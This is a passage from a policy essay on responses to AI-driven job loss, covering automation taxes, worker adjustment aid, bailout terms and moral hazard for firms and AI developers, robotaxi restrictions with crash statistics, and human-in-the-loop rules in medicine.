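In their argument, a firm deciding whether to automate weighs the cost of the technology against the wages it will save, converting later savings into today's money at the market interest rate. A clerk who loses her job to automation needs time to find another one and learn to do it, so her income falls now and recovers later. If she could borrow against the later income, she could spread the loss over many years. But few banks will lend to an unemployed clerk on the chance that she will have a good job in three years. She has to cut her spending sharply, so an extra dollar now is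 worth much more to her than the interest rate implies. Firms have no reason to take this into account, so they automate too fast.

For example, suppose a firm would only break even by automating a clerk's job. The clerk would lose $20,000 this year while she retrained, then earn $21,500 more next year in a better job. If she could borrow the $20,000 at 5%, she would repay $21,000 and come out $500 ahead. If she can't borrow, she may be so short of money that she would need at least $1.30 next year to make up for each dollar she loses now, or $26,000 in total. Automating the job would then leave her worse off and the firm no better off.

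In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the government can tax automation but can't fully make up for the loans that displaced workers are unable to get. Its best policy is to slow automation while these workers are moving to new jobs, and the case for this weakens once they have moved. When Beraja and Zorzi fitted a more detailed version of the model to data, the best pace of automation was considerably slower than the one firms chose. Slowing automation still helped when unemployment support was generous.

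The same example shows why paying workers directly may be better. A grant or loan of $20,000 would solve the clerk's problem without delaying anything. A tax, by contrast, discourages even projects that displace nobody, or that displace people with plenty of savings. The argument for a tax is therefore strongest where governments are bad at getting money to displaced workers. TAA's record suggests the US government is, since even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. However, Congress couldn't keep TAA running, so it might not manage a well-timed tax on automation either.

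Most of the protection described so far does not fit this argument. For example, a law that reserves college teaching for people isn't designed to end once lecturers have had time to move to other work, and it doesn't help them move. A temporary limit on how many jobs an employer could automate each year would fit better, especially if it came with wage insurance.

### A version of TAA for AI

Government officials, members of Congress and AI companies have suggested TAA as a model for helping workers displaced by AI, though Leibenluft complains that they seldom consider what went wrong with it. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposes extending TAA to everyone who permanently loses a job to trade, technology or a major change in government policy. The Department of Labor would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, and use that list and the details of each layoff to decide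 who qualifies.

It would be harder to prove that AI caused a layoff than that imports did. Imports appear in customs statistics, and investigators can ask a company for its sales figures, yet TAA's investigators still disagreed often enough for Hyman to base a study on their differences. No comparable record exists when an insurer starts using AI, and the insurer may have been losing customers anyway. Leibenluft therefore recommends making workers in certain high-risk occupations automatically eligible, with a fixed deadline for approving help. He would also raise support for all unemployed people first and add any AI programme on top. Otherwise a well-paid analyst who lost her job to AI might get far more help than a cleaner whose employer had closed.

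Aid could also change what employers admit on layoff notices like New York's. Under TAA, companies filed about 36% of petitions, since their former staff would benefit at public expense. If naming AI on a form got workers retraining and income support, many more employers would probably name it, including some whose layoffs had other causes. Some might also lay off more people, knowing the government would support them. Hyman raises this possibility about TAA, though he thinks it was unlikely to outweigh the benefits.

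A programme that depends on layoffs would also miss many of the people AI affects. A freelance translator whose clients switch to AI has no employer to file a petition, and neither does a graduate whom nobody hires because AI does the junior work. TAA was built around factories. In the 2021 fiscal year, 80,588 of its 107,454 beneficiaries came from manufacturing and only 2,227 from the information sector (Gresser 2022, *The Trade Adjustment Assistance program expired June 30*).

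A programme of that size could have covered about three-quarters of the job cuts that American employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026, but it would be far too small if AI displaced workers on the scale that Chinese imports did. Leibenluft suggests a fund that grows with displacement, perhaps with money from taxes on the companies that profit most from AI. Depending on its design, such a tax might also slow automation a little, as Beraja and Zorzi recommend. Congress set up a similar trust fund for TAA in the 1974 law, which was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation.

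## What did industry rescues achieve, and did rescued firms take more risks?

TAA helped workers whose factories had closed, while a bailout keeps the firm open in the hope that its workers, suppliers and customers will benefit too. Governments have bailed out firms on very different terms, which seem to have mattered more than the amount of money.

### Rescue with forced restructuring: the American carmakers

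By the end of 2008 General Motors (GM) and Chrysler were running out of cash. Car sales had collapsed and banks had stopped lending. President Bush lent the two companies $17.4 billion to keep them operating until his successor took office. In March 2009 President Obama's officials rejected both companies' recovery plans, pushed out GM's chief executive, and gave GM 60 days and Chrysler 30 to produce better plans. Both then went through Chapter 11, the part of American bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while a court reorganises its debts.

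GM's shareholders lost everything, and its bondholders had to exchange what GM owed them for a small minority of the new company's shares. GM dropped Pontiac, Saturn and other brands, closed plants and hired new workers at much lower wages. The government took a 61% stake. Steven Rattner, who led Obama's auto task force, said the principle was that "everyone took a haircut", according to Axios' *Rethinking government bailouts amid airline industry crisis* (2021).

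The government put about $80 billion into the two carmakers and their finance arms and got back about $70 billion, losing a little over $9 billion. If the rescue saved 100,000 jobs, the loss was about $90,000 per job. Defenders of the rescue say it saved far more jobs, because parts suppliers would have failed too, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger, economists who had advised the Obama administration, wrote in *A Retrospective Look at Rescuing and Restructuring General Motors and Chrysler* (2015) that they were relieved by the result and surprised by how much the car industry contributed to the recovery. They are hardly neutral judges, but Goolsbee had opposed saving Chrysler. He argued that its customers would buy from GM and Ford instead, so closing it would eliminate fewer jobs than it seemed and would strengthen those two companies.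 Obama saved Chrysler on the condition that it form an alliance with the Italian carmaker Fiat.

A book chapter summarised on the Mercatus Center page *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that the government distorted the bankruptcy process to rescue companies that an ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved. But a company needs a large loan to get through Chapter 11, and in early 2009 hardly any private lender would have provided one. The chapter acknowledges that some less intrusive government help might have been necessary.

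### Rescue without it: the airlines

When the pandemic began in 2020, American air travel fell by more than 90%. Congress created the Payroll Support Program, which gave airlines and their contractors grants to cover wages, and renewed it twice. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026) puts the total at $59 billion. In return, the airlines had to maintain employment, limit executives' pay, and temporarily stop paying dividends and buying back shares. The larger recipients also gave the Treasury $15 billion in notes, which are promises to repay part of the money, and warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a fixed price.

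The government did not require the airlines to restructure. Shareholders kept their shares, and lenders kept their claims. The Treasury sold most of the warrants in 2024, including those from a separate loan programme, for $557 million, about 1% of what it had given out in grants. By this measure, the German government did better. It took a 20% stake in Lufthansa and sold the shares at a profit of €760 million.

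The cost of each job kept depends on how many jobs were in danger:

- The New York Times estimated that the aid had kept about 75,000 aviation workers employed at roughly $300,000 each, according to FlyerTalk's *Airline Bailouts Saved Jobs, While Boosting Executive Salaries*.
- De Rugy and Leff (2020), in *The Economic Case against a Second Airline Payroll Bailout*, looked at the $25 billion that airlines were requesting for a second round. They counted 35,000 jobs at risk, which comes to about $715,000 for each job over six months.
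- Amel, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the Payroll Support Program for Airline Workers*, a paper by consultants whom the airlines' trade group had retained, estimated that a second round would save more than 100,000 jobs. On that count, $25 billion would still be nearly $250,000 per job.

Doug Parker, then head of American Airlines, called the $300,000 figure "bad math", according to View from the Wing's *Don't Let American Airlines Rewrite History On Government Subsidies*. But even the figure based on the industry's estimate is several times what most airline workers earn in six months. The programme paid the wages of all staff, including the many the airlines would have kept anyway. Sara Nelson, president of a flight attendants' union, told Axios that the aid still saved taxpayers money, because the workers kept paying taxes and did not claim unemployment benefits.

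By the summer of 2020, airlines had other sources of money. They raised over $50 billion from private lenders between March and September, and Delta alone borrowed $9 billion at an average interest rate of 4.75%, using its frequent-flyer scheme as security. The Congressional Budget Office thinks the large airlines might also have used Chapter 11 bankruptcy, though not all at once. It suggests that the government aid may in some cases have benefited shareholders and lenders, a concern that *Lessons Learned from Support to Business during COVID-19* (Chodorow-Reich, Iverson and Sunderam, 2023) also raises. A grant that pays a pilot's salary frees the same amount of the airline's own money for other uses.

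Airlines easily got around the most important condition, keeping staff. They could not dismiss people, so they paid them to leave. About 50,000 took early retirement or left voluntarily in 2020, and the number of full-time-equivalent jobs fell by 17% over the year. When passengers came back, the airlines were short of staff. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, blames early retirements and pauses in training, among other factors. De Rugy and Leff (2022), in *The 2020 Bailouts Left Airlines, the Economy, and the Federal Budget*, report that American Airlines kept paying its pilots, as the law required, but did not keep up the training they needed to fly. If a government paid a company to keep the staff who are supposed to supervise AI, their skills could lapse in the same way.

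### Planned closure: German coal

Germany's hard-coal mines employed about 600,000 people in 1957. Imported oil and cheaper foreign coal then undercut them, and for decades governments covered much of the difference between what German coal cost and what it would sell for. By the mid-2000s the subsidies cost roughly €2.5 billion a year for about 35,000 remaining workers, or around €70,000 per worker.

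In 2007 the federal government, the two mining states, the mining company RAG and the miners' union agreed to end the subsidies by 2018. RAG moved miners from closing pits to those still open, and older miners left early on payments that lasted until their pensions began. The last mine, Prosper-Haniel in the Ruhr, closed in December 2018. A foundation now pays to pump water out of the old mines, and the pumping will have to continue indefinitely.

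The closure succeeded on its own terms because it was orderly and the miners were not thrown out of work. But it came half a century after the mines had become uncompetitive, and most of the expense came from that delay. Germany could set the pace of closure because foreign coal did not improve dramatically from one year to the next. A similar agreement for an industry that AI undercuts would have less time. The software company in the earlier example, which loses a fifth of its customers each year, would have about 9% of them left after the eleven years the miners had.

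### Why a firm that expects rescue gambles

Each bailout also affects firms that have not yet failed, because people take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

Suppose a company has assets worth 100 and owes its lenders 90, so its owners' share is worth 10. It can carry on as before, or bet on a new product that is equally likely to raise its assets to 130 or cut them to 60. The bet would reduce the company's assets to 95 on average, but it would double the owners' share to 20 on average, because they would get 40 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The lenders would lose 30 if it failed.

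Lenders who expect this might protect themselves by demanding 120 instead of 90. They would then get 120 if the bet succeeded and 60 if it failed, an average of 90. The owners could expect only 5, so they would not place the bet. But if everybody expects the state to cover the lenders' losses, the lenders again ask for only 90, the owners can again expect 20, and the company places the bet. Half the time the bet fails, and the taxpayer pays 30.

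In the example, wiping out the owners during a rescue doesn't change the bet, because they would have had nothing left anyway. The lenders' fear of losing money makes the company cautious. By this reasoning, the GM rescue, which imposed heavy losses on bondholders, did less to encourage gambling than the airline grants, which imposed none. It may still have encouraged some, because Chrysler had already received federal help in 1980, and its second rescue is unlikely to have convinced anyone that there would be no third.

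De Rugy and Leff report that after the airline rescue, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, told investors that the airline had shown that "governments will be there for us if ever needed again".

### What banks did after government aid

The best evidence on whether rescued firms take more risks comes from banks. During the financial crisis, the Treasury invested $205 billion in American banks under the Capital Purchase Program. Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios*, used data on which banks applied to compare those that regulators approved with similar banks they turned down. An earlier version, Duchin and Sosyura (2012), has the detailed figures.

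Approved banks did not lend noticeably more than refused banks, but they lent to riskier borrowers. Their approval rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with that of refused banks. They shifted their corporate lending towards companies with volatile cash flow and weak interest coverage. They also bought more risky securities and fewer safe ones such as Treasury bonds.

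Regulators could not easily see the change. Capital rules group assets into broad classes and require the same capital against everything in a class, so a bank can replace a safe mortgage with a riskier one without changing its capital ratio. The approved banks' ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to the others', which made them look safer, but their risk of default rose by 21.4% by Duchin and Sosyura's measure.

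The Treasury may have approved banks that were about to become riskier anyway. Duchin and Sosyura tried to allow for this by using the banks' geographical links to members of the House finance committees, which affected approval but, they argue, did not otherwise affect risk, and their results held. I think the stronger evidence comes from a group of banks that won approval but never received the money. They increased their risks about as much as the banks that did. The cause therefore seems to have been approval, which marked these banks as ones the government would protect, rather than the money itself. The effect was also stronger at larger banks, which have better reason to expect help. Esade's *Risky business* describes a later study, covering 1980 to 2014, that also found that bailouts encourage banks to take risks.

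Banks can change their risks unusually quickly. A trader can do it in an afternoon, while an insurer or a carmaker would need longer. The financial risks in this study also differ from danger to the public, although a company that bets everything on an untested AI system may create both.

### When firms run short of money for safety

Refusing to rescue a struggling firm also has dangers. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched injury records from American workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with their parent companies' accounts. When a company's debt rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation) relative to its assets, injuries were about 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that kept somebody off work were 6.5% higher.

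Companies with more debt might have more injuries for some other reason, such as bad management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. Each time, injuries tended to fall at companies that gained cash and rise at those that lost it, especially if they were already deep in debt. None of the three tests is conclusive, and an older study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. But their sample was small, and a firm can become more dangerous without breaking a rule that an inspector would notice.

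The explanation is plausible. Replacing a worn valve costs money today, and the accident it would prevent probably won't happen this year, so a company struggling to survive the next quarter will tend to put off the replacement. Cohn and Wardlaw mention the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. Investigators blamed it partly on a decision not to replace such a valve.

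Pressure from lenders can also make workplaces less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control, and attributes this to the cost-cutting that creditors demand. So the lender discipline that keeps a firm from gambling may also lead it to neglect safety.

People disagree about whether financial trouble makes airlines less safe. De Rugy and Leff say past bankruptcies show that airlines can go on flying safely. Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies that found airlines with lower profit margins were more likely to have serious accidents. Both could be right, because a company in Chapter 11 stops paying most of its old debts for a time and so may have more money for maintenance than it did while it was trying to avoid bankruptcy.

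### An incumbent adopting AI under pressure

The insurer in the earlier example could switch to its claims system at once, or it could keep the 180 clerks for another three months to check the system's decisions against their own, which would cost about $2.25 million in wages. Keeping the clerks is like the new valve. If the insurer is short of cash and nobody is likely to rescue it, Cohn and Wardlaw's finding should apply, and it will probably skip the check. Most firms that AI undercuts will be in this position, because most are too small for a government to notice. Lending these firms money for testing would make the public safer, provided they spent it on that.

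Moral hazard matters more for large firms whose collapse would frighten politicians, and it starts before they are in trouble. It can affect which risks they take as well as how much risk. Duchin and Sosyura found that approved banks moved mainly into assets that would all do badly at the same time. They suggest the banks may have been counting on this, since governments are more likely to step in when many firms fail together. By the same logic, a big insurer might feel safer using the same AI system as all its rivals, because the government would be more likely to rescue a whole industry than one company whose unusual system failed.

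Extra money does not always make firms more careful, either. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied American metal mines when world prices changed. Injuries fell when a mine had more cash without a rise in the price of its metal. When that price rose, injuries increased substantially, because the production lost to time spent on safety had become more valuable. A rescue paid to an incumbent in a shrinking market resembles the extra cash. The same money paid to a company in a boom would be more like the price rise, and AI developers have been in a boom.

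### Could AI companies be next?

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" for the loans that pay for AI chips. Within hours she withdrew the remark and said OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. However, he said it had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers, and if one failed, others would take its place.

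Sacks's argument is the one Goolsbee made about Chrysler, and it too works for one failure but not for several. The companies that pay for AI increasingly depend on one another. Chip makers invest in developers, who spend the money on chips, and firms such as CoreWeave borrow to buy chips and rent them out to developers, so trouble at one company could spread to the others. If a crash reached pension funds and banks, officials would be rescuing the financial system, and AI companies would also benefit, much as airlines' lenders did.

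National security would be another argument for a rescue, and governments have interpreted it broadly. The pandemic law that helped the airlines also authorised up to $17 billion in loans to businesses critical to national security. The Treasury lent a little over $700 million, about 95% of it to Yellow, a trucking company. Yellow went bankrupt in 2023 and repaid the loan by selling its assets. A company that trains military-grade AI models would find it much easier to argue that it is critical to national security.

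### What a rescue would do to the speed of AI

A guarantee given in advance would speed up AI development the most. If a developer borrows $50 billion at 9% and a federal guarantee would lower the rate to 5%, it saves $2 billion a year, which it can spend on more chips. Lenders would also stop checking carefully whether the next model will earn back its cost. This is moral hazard, and it would apply to the most important danger, since a developer that bets on being first has a strong reason to hurry.

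Rescuing an AI developer after a crash would affect the pace of AI development less than it might seem. De Rugy and Leff point out that when an airline closes, another airline takes over its aircraft and landing slots. Similarly, a failed developer's rivals could buy its data centres cheaply and hire its researchers. A crash would stop the building of new data centres, because investors who had just lost money would not pay for them. Keeping a developer's existing services running would therefore not change the pace much, but a government that paid for its planned data centres would undo most of the slowdown.

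Letting an AI developer fail could put dangerous models up for sale. Under American law, if a company cannot reorganise, a trustee sells its assets to pay the creditors. The developer's most valuable asset might be the weights of its best models, including any it had judged too dangerous to release, and the trustee's job would be to get a good price for them. Long before that point, a developer short of money would be tempted to release models early and to cut safety research that earns nothing that year, just as other firms short of money put off replacing valves.

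### Conditions a government could attach

So the choice between rescue and failure matters less for safety than the terms, and the past rescues suggest which terms would work.

The government could bar a developer that took public money from training any larger model until outside testers had examined its current ones. Officials could measure size as California's law does, by the number of operations used in training. The condition would be a heavy burden on the company, and it would be hard to impose while rivals kept training larger models.

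A government that rescues an AI company could protect the company's safety work from cuts. The airlines' experience suggests that a headcount rule would not work, because the company could keep its safety researchers on the payroll but give them no computing power, or persuade them to leave. It would be better to list the safety tests the company must complete and pay the aid in instalments as it completes them.

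A government that rescued an AI company could control what happens to the model weights by keeping a veto over any sale and a right to inspect the company's security. It could also refuse to let the company leave its liabilities behind. When GM went through bankruptcy, a new company bought its good assets and later argued that the purchase freed it from claims over crashes before 2009 caused by defective ignition switches. An appeals court largely rejected the argument in 2016, but courts might not protect people harmed by an AI system in the same way.

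How much of this a government can get will depend on timing. When the Treasury offered airlines up to $29 billion in loans on strict terms, they and related businesses borrowed less than $2 billion, partly because they could get grants on easier terms. A developer that can still raise money privately would turn down a condition it disliked. Once it can't, it would accept almost anything, but by then it might already have dismissed its safety staff. A government could avoid some of this problem by publishing its terms before anybody needs them, including how much a developer's lenders would lose. The lenders would then have a reason to watch what the developer does with their money.

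Governments find shares the most attractive condition of a rescue because they can recover some of the cost, as Germany did with Lufthansa. Shares also give the state a financial interest in the company's success. A treasury that owned 61% of an AI developer would make more money the sooner the developer's models reached customers, while the same government would have to decide whether those models were safe.

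## Do bans and rules requiring a human make the public safer?

Bans and rules requiring a human restrict the AI itself, and their supporters usually cite both safety and jobs, but these goals can conflict. A city that bans robotaxis (self-driving taxis) saves its drivers' jobs whether or not the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars are safer, the ban saves those jobs but leads to more people being hurt in crashes.

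### How drivers kept robotaxis out

By June 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten American cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). It gave none in Massachusetts, New York or Minnesota, in large part because of drivers' organisations.

The Massachusetts governor's office planned to legalise driverless ride services through a clause in the Mass Wins Act, an economic development bill. It dropped the clause in spring 2026, after labour leaders met the state's economic development secretary. Wilkins (2026) reports this in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, citing the Boston Globe. The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state, and Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, told the Globe that unions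 are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". Wilkins does not mention crash data. In October, however, drivers' unions warned a committee in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about both economic and safety risks, as Petersen (2026) reports in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*.

New York's officials gave several reasons for restricting robotaxis. The city let Waymo test its cars for six months with a person behind the wheel, but the permit expired in March 2026, according to *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January to legalise commercial pilots in the rest of the state, then withdrew the proposal a month later. State law still requires a driver with a hand on the wheel. Midori Valdivia, who heads the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, said she was watching how robotaxis affected safety, congestion, emergency services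 and driver pay in other cities, and was concerned, "not least", about the livelihoods of 180,000 drivers. City Journal, a magazine sympathetic to robotaxis, considers jobs the main reason they remain illegal in New York.

Minneapolis came closest to a rule requiring a human in the loop. Waymo began testing there in November 2025 with fewer than ten cars, each with a driver. Within weeks, several council members wanted to stop it, arguing that it would put thousands of mostly immigrant drivers out of work (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Some Minneapolis City Council members want to stop Waymo driverless cars*, 2025). By September 2026, four members had proposed an ordinance requiring every robotaxi to carry a licensed driver who is paid at least the minimum wage and has immediate access to the steering and brakes. No other American city had proposed anything similar, according to Rogelberg's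 *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (2026).

MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) describes a public hearing where drivers talked about rent and groceries. Robin Wonsley, who co-wrote the ordinance, added that Waymo's cars had caused traffic jams in other cities, got in the way of first responders and passed stopped school buses. The other side also had a safety argument, since Waymo's figures show fewer crashes for its cars than for human drivers. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, said that drivers sometimes suddenly cancelled his rides and that he might prefer a driverless car.

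The council passed the ordinance and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, calling it a back-door ban. On 15 October an override attempt got seven of the nine votes it needed, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). Frey's description seems fair. A robotaxi with a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so Waymo would probably have stayed away. That would have saved the existing drivers' jobs but created few jobs for monitors.

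Parts of the proposal did suit a safety purpose. It would not have taken effect until October 2027, and Wonsley said the delay would let the council adjust the rules as it learned more about safety and job losses. But the minimum-wage clause is hard to explain except as a jobs measure.

### What the crash figures show

The best independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. It compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. A fair comparison is difficult because companies had to tell federal regulators about even tiny bumps, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving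 cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name.

Only 22% of the crashes met that criterion. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which is more recent and covers more than five times the distance. The two sources agree closely about crashes that injure somebody:

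| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million, to 2024 | 271 million, to June 2026 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 81% fewer | 82% fewer |

The rates differ because the sources count crashes differently. Waymo includes any crash in which somebody alleges an injury, while Teoh and colleagues include only those they thought worth reporting to the police. For human drivers, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and it gives more weight to the busier parts of a city where its cars do most of their driving. The method matters most in San Francisco, where the human rate is 6.71 in Waymo's figures and 1.27 in the IIHS study. Even by the IIHS figure, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes there.

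Waymo's cars are especially good at avoiding the crashes that careless drivers cause. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40% less often, though that difference could be chance. Waymo reports that its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and estimates that human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. Its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers. The IIHS study found no advantage with cyclists, but it included only three such crashes.

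Some of the advantage comes from having fewer people on board, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes were empty. There is also too little data to conclude much about deaths. At a rate of about 0.02 fatal crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about one in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none up to 2024 could easily be luck.

Robotaxis compete with professional drivers, who crash less per mile than the public. In July 2026, the advocacy group Open Plans and a research team at Hunter College in New York, led by the former traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz, compared the two. They reported that Waymo's cars had serious crashes at 1.5 times the rate of New York's for-hire vehicles, according to Gothamist. The team retracted the analysis after Waymo pointed out flaws in it. The revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes than the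 for-hire vehicles and 87% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Schwartz told Nessen he now expects robotaxis to become clearly safer than professional drivers at some point. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, Open Plans still considers the record too short for firm conclusions.

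### Failures that crash rates miss

Crash counts leave out some harms, such as an ambulance arriving late because of a stalled robotaxi. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked streets until the company suspended its service. More jams followed on 4 July 2026. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had promoted Waymo's expansion, then backed a bill in Congress on how driverless cars behave, especially around first responders (DiFeliciantonio 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

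Waymo has also recalled its entire American fleet because a software fault let cars drive at high speed in freeway work zones. Critics raised this among other safety concerns in MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Neither crash comparison would have revealed the fault, because both leave out freeways. Federal investigators are looking into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

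These failures differ from ordinary bad driving because one mistake in Waymo's software can appear in thousands of cars in 15 cities on the same day, while a tired taxi driver endangers people on one street. A good average safety record over past miles is therefore weaker evidence about next month than the same record would be for an equal number of separate drivers.

A paid monitor would probably have helped during the power cut, since a licensed driver could have moved the car out of the way. A monitor is less likely to prevent a crash. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that the monotony of supervising partly automated cars can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a paid operator was at the wheel. Federal investigators found that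 the operator had been looking at her phone.

Waymo could largely settle whether a human supervisor makes its cars safer by publishing how many miles they drive under supervision. Of its 89 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened while a person was supervising, but the company publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate whether supervised cars crash more or less often than driverless ones. The Minneapolis council could have made publishing the supervised mileage a condition of a licence.

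### What a year's delay costs

Waymo's cars had driven 3.2 million miles in Austin by June 2025, according to the trade site EVMagz, and 21.1 million by June 2026, an increase of about 18 million miles in a year. Suppose a ban delays a service of that size in Minneapolis by a year.

Human drivers, at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, would have about 67 over that distance. Waymo's cars, at 0.67, would have about 12. The delay would therefore result in about 55 more injury crashes in the city, three or four of them with serious injuries.

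If the safety gain is half as large, meaning robotaxis have 41% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, the number of injury crashes caused by the delay falls to about 28. That reduction is more pessimistic than the revised Hunter figure of 62%, but it is reasonable for Minneapolis because none of the five cities in Waymo's data has a snowy winter.

The calculation also counts each robotaxi mile as replacing a mile that a person would have driven. Some won't, because people will take a robotaxi instead of a bus. Open Plans also expects the cars to drive around empty where parking is scarce. Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues that Waymo's cars have not replaced dangerous car trips. The second column below shows the result if only 60% of robotaxi miles replace human driving.

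| Injury crashes that a year's delay would cost | All miles replace human driving | 60% do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's rates | 55 | 28 |
| Waymo's rates, half the gain | 28 | 1 |
| IIHS rates | 22 | 11 |
| IIHS rates, half the gain | 11 | 0 |

At Waymo's full safety gain, the cars reduce injuries if more than about 18% of their miles replace human driving. If the gain is half as large, the threshold rises to 59%. In that case, if only half of the miles replaced human driving, delaying the cars by a year would prevent about six injury crashes.

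On this evidence, keeping robotaxis out probably makes the public less safe, though by an uncertain amount. The ban would make the public safer only if the cars did much worse in snow and also added a lot of traffic. Both are possible in Minneapolis, and a limited service over one winter would help test both. A city could also let the cars in and compensate the drivers, who would otherwise bear most of the cost of safer streets.

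### Keeping clinicians in charge

Doctors and nurses start from a stronger position than drivers because the law already reserves much of their work for licence holders. California passed a law in 2026 that keeps health care decisions with licensed staff. An earlier California law, SB 1120, has done this for health insurers' refusals of treatment since January 2025, and Washington State now has a similar law.

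Requiring a human to make the decision can protect the public when software lacks relevant information. Suppose software recommends sending a patient home because his blood tests are normal. The nurse can see that he is confused and struggling to stand, and she knows that he lives alone. If she has the authority to decide, she keeps him in. She could also lose her licence over a bad decision, which gives her a personal reason to get it right.

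The same rule protects her job, since a hospital can't give her decisions to the software. Unlike the Minneapolis ordinance, it allows the technology, so patients can benefit from both the software and the nurse. But a rule about who decides doesn't guarantee that person enough time to think. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it was accurate, having licensed doctors make those decisions did the patients little good.

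### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks lawmakers have relied on human oversight without checking that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, since they defer to the algorithm when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. Green also argues that the requirement does harm by making officials more comfortable using a faulty system and by shifting blame from those who chose the system to the person overseeing it. He would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

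Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That loss was fairly small, about 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in decision-making tasks, the kind most human-in-the-loop rules cover.

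Whether combining people with AI improved accuracy depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and AI 73%, but together they reached 69% because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% and AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who were good at the task also seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI.

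Newer studies in medicine have found similar results. Goh and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual references scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases leave out examining the patient, where the nurse in the example had her advantage, but current models are far better than GPT-4.

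Working with AI may also weaken the skills that oversight depends on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the fall.

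A human-in-the-loop rule protects patients while clinicians perform better than the software or have information it lacks. As the software improves, the same rule can start to harm patients, and nobody will notice the change unless someone compares clinicians' performance with the software's.

### One radiologist or two

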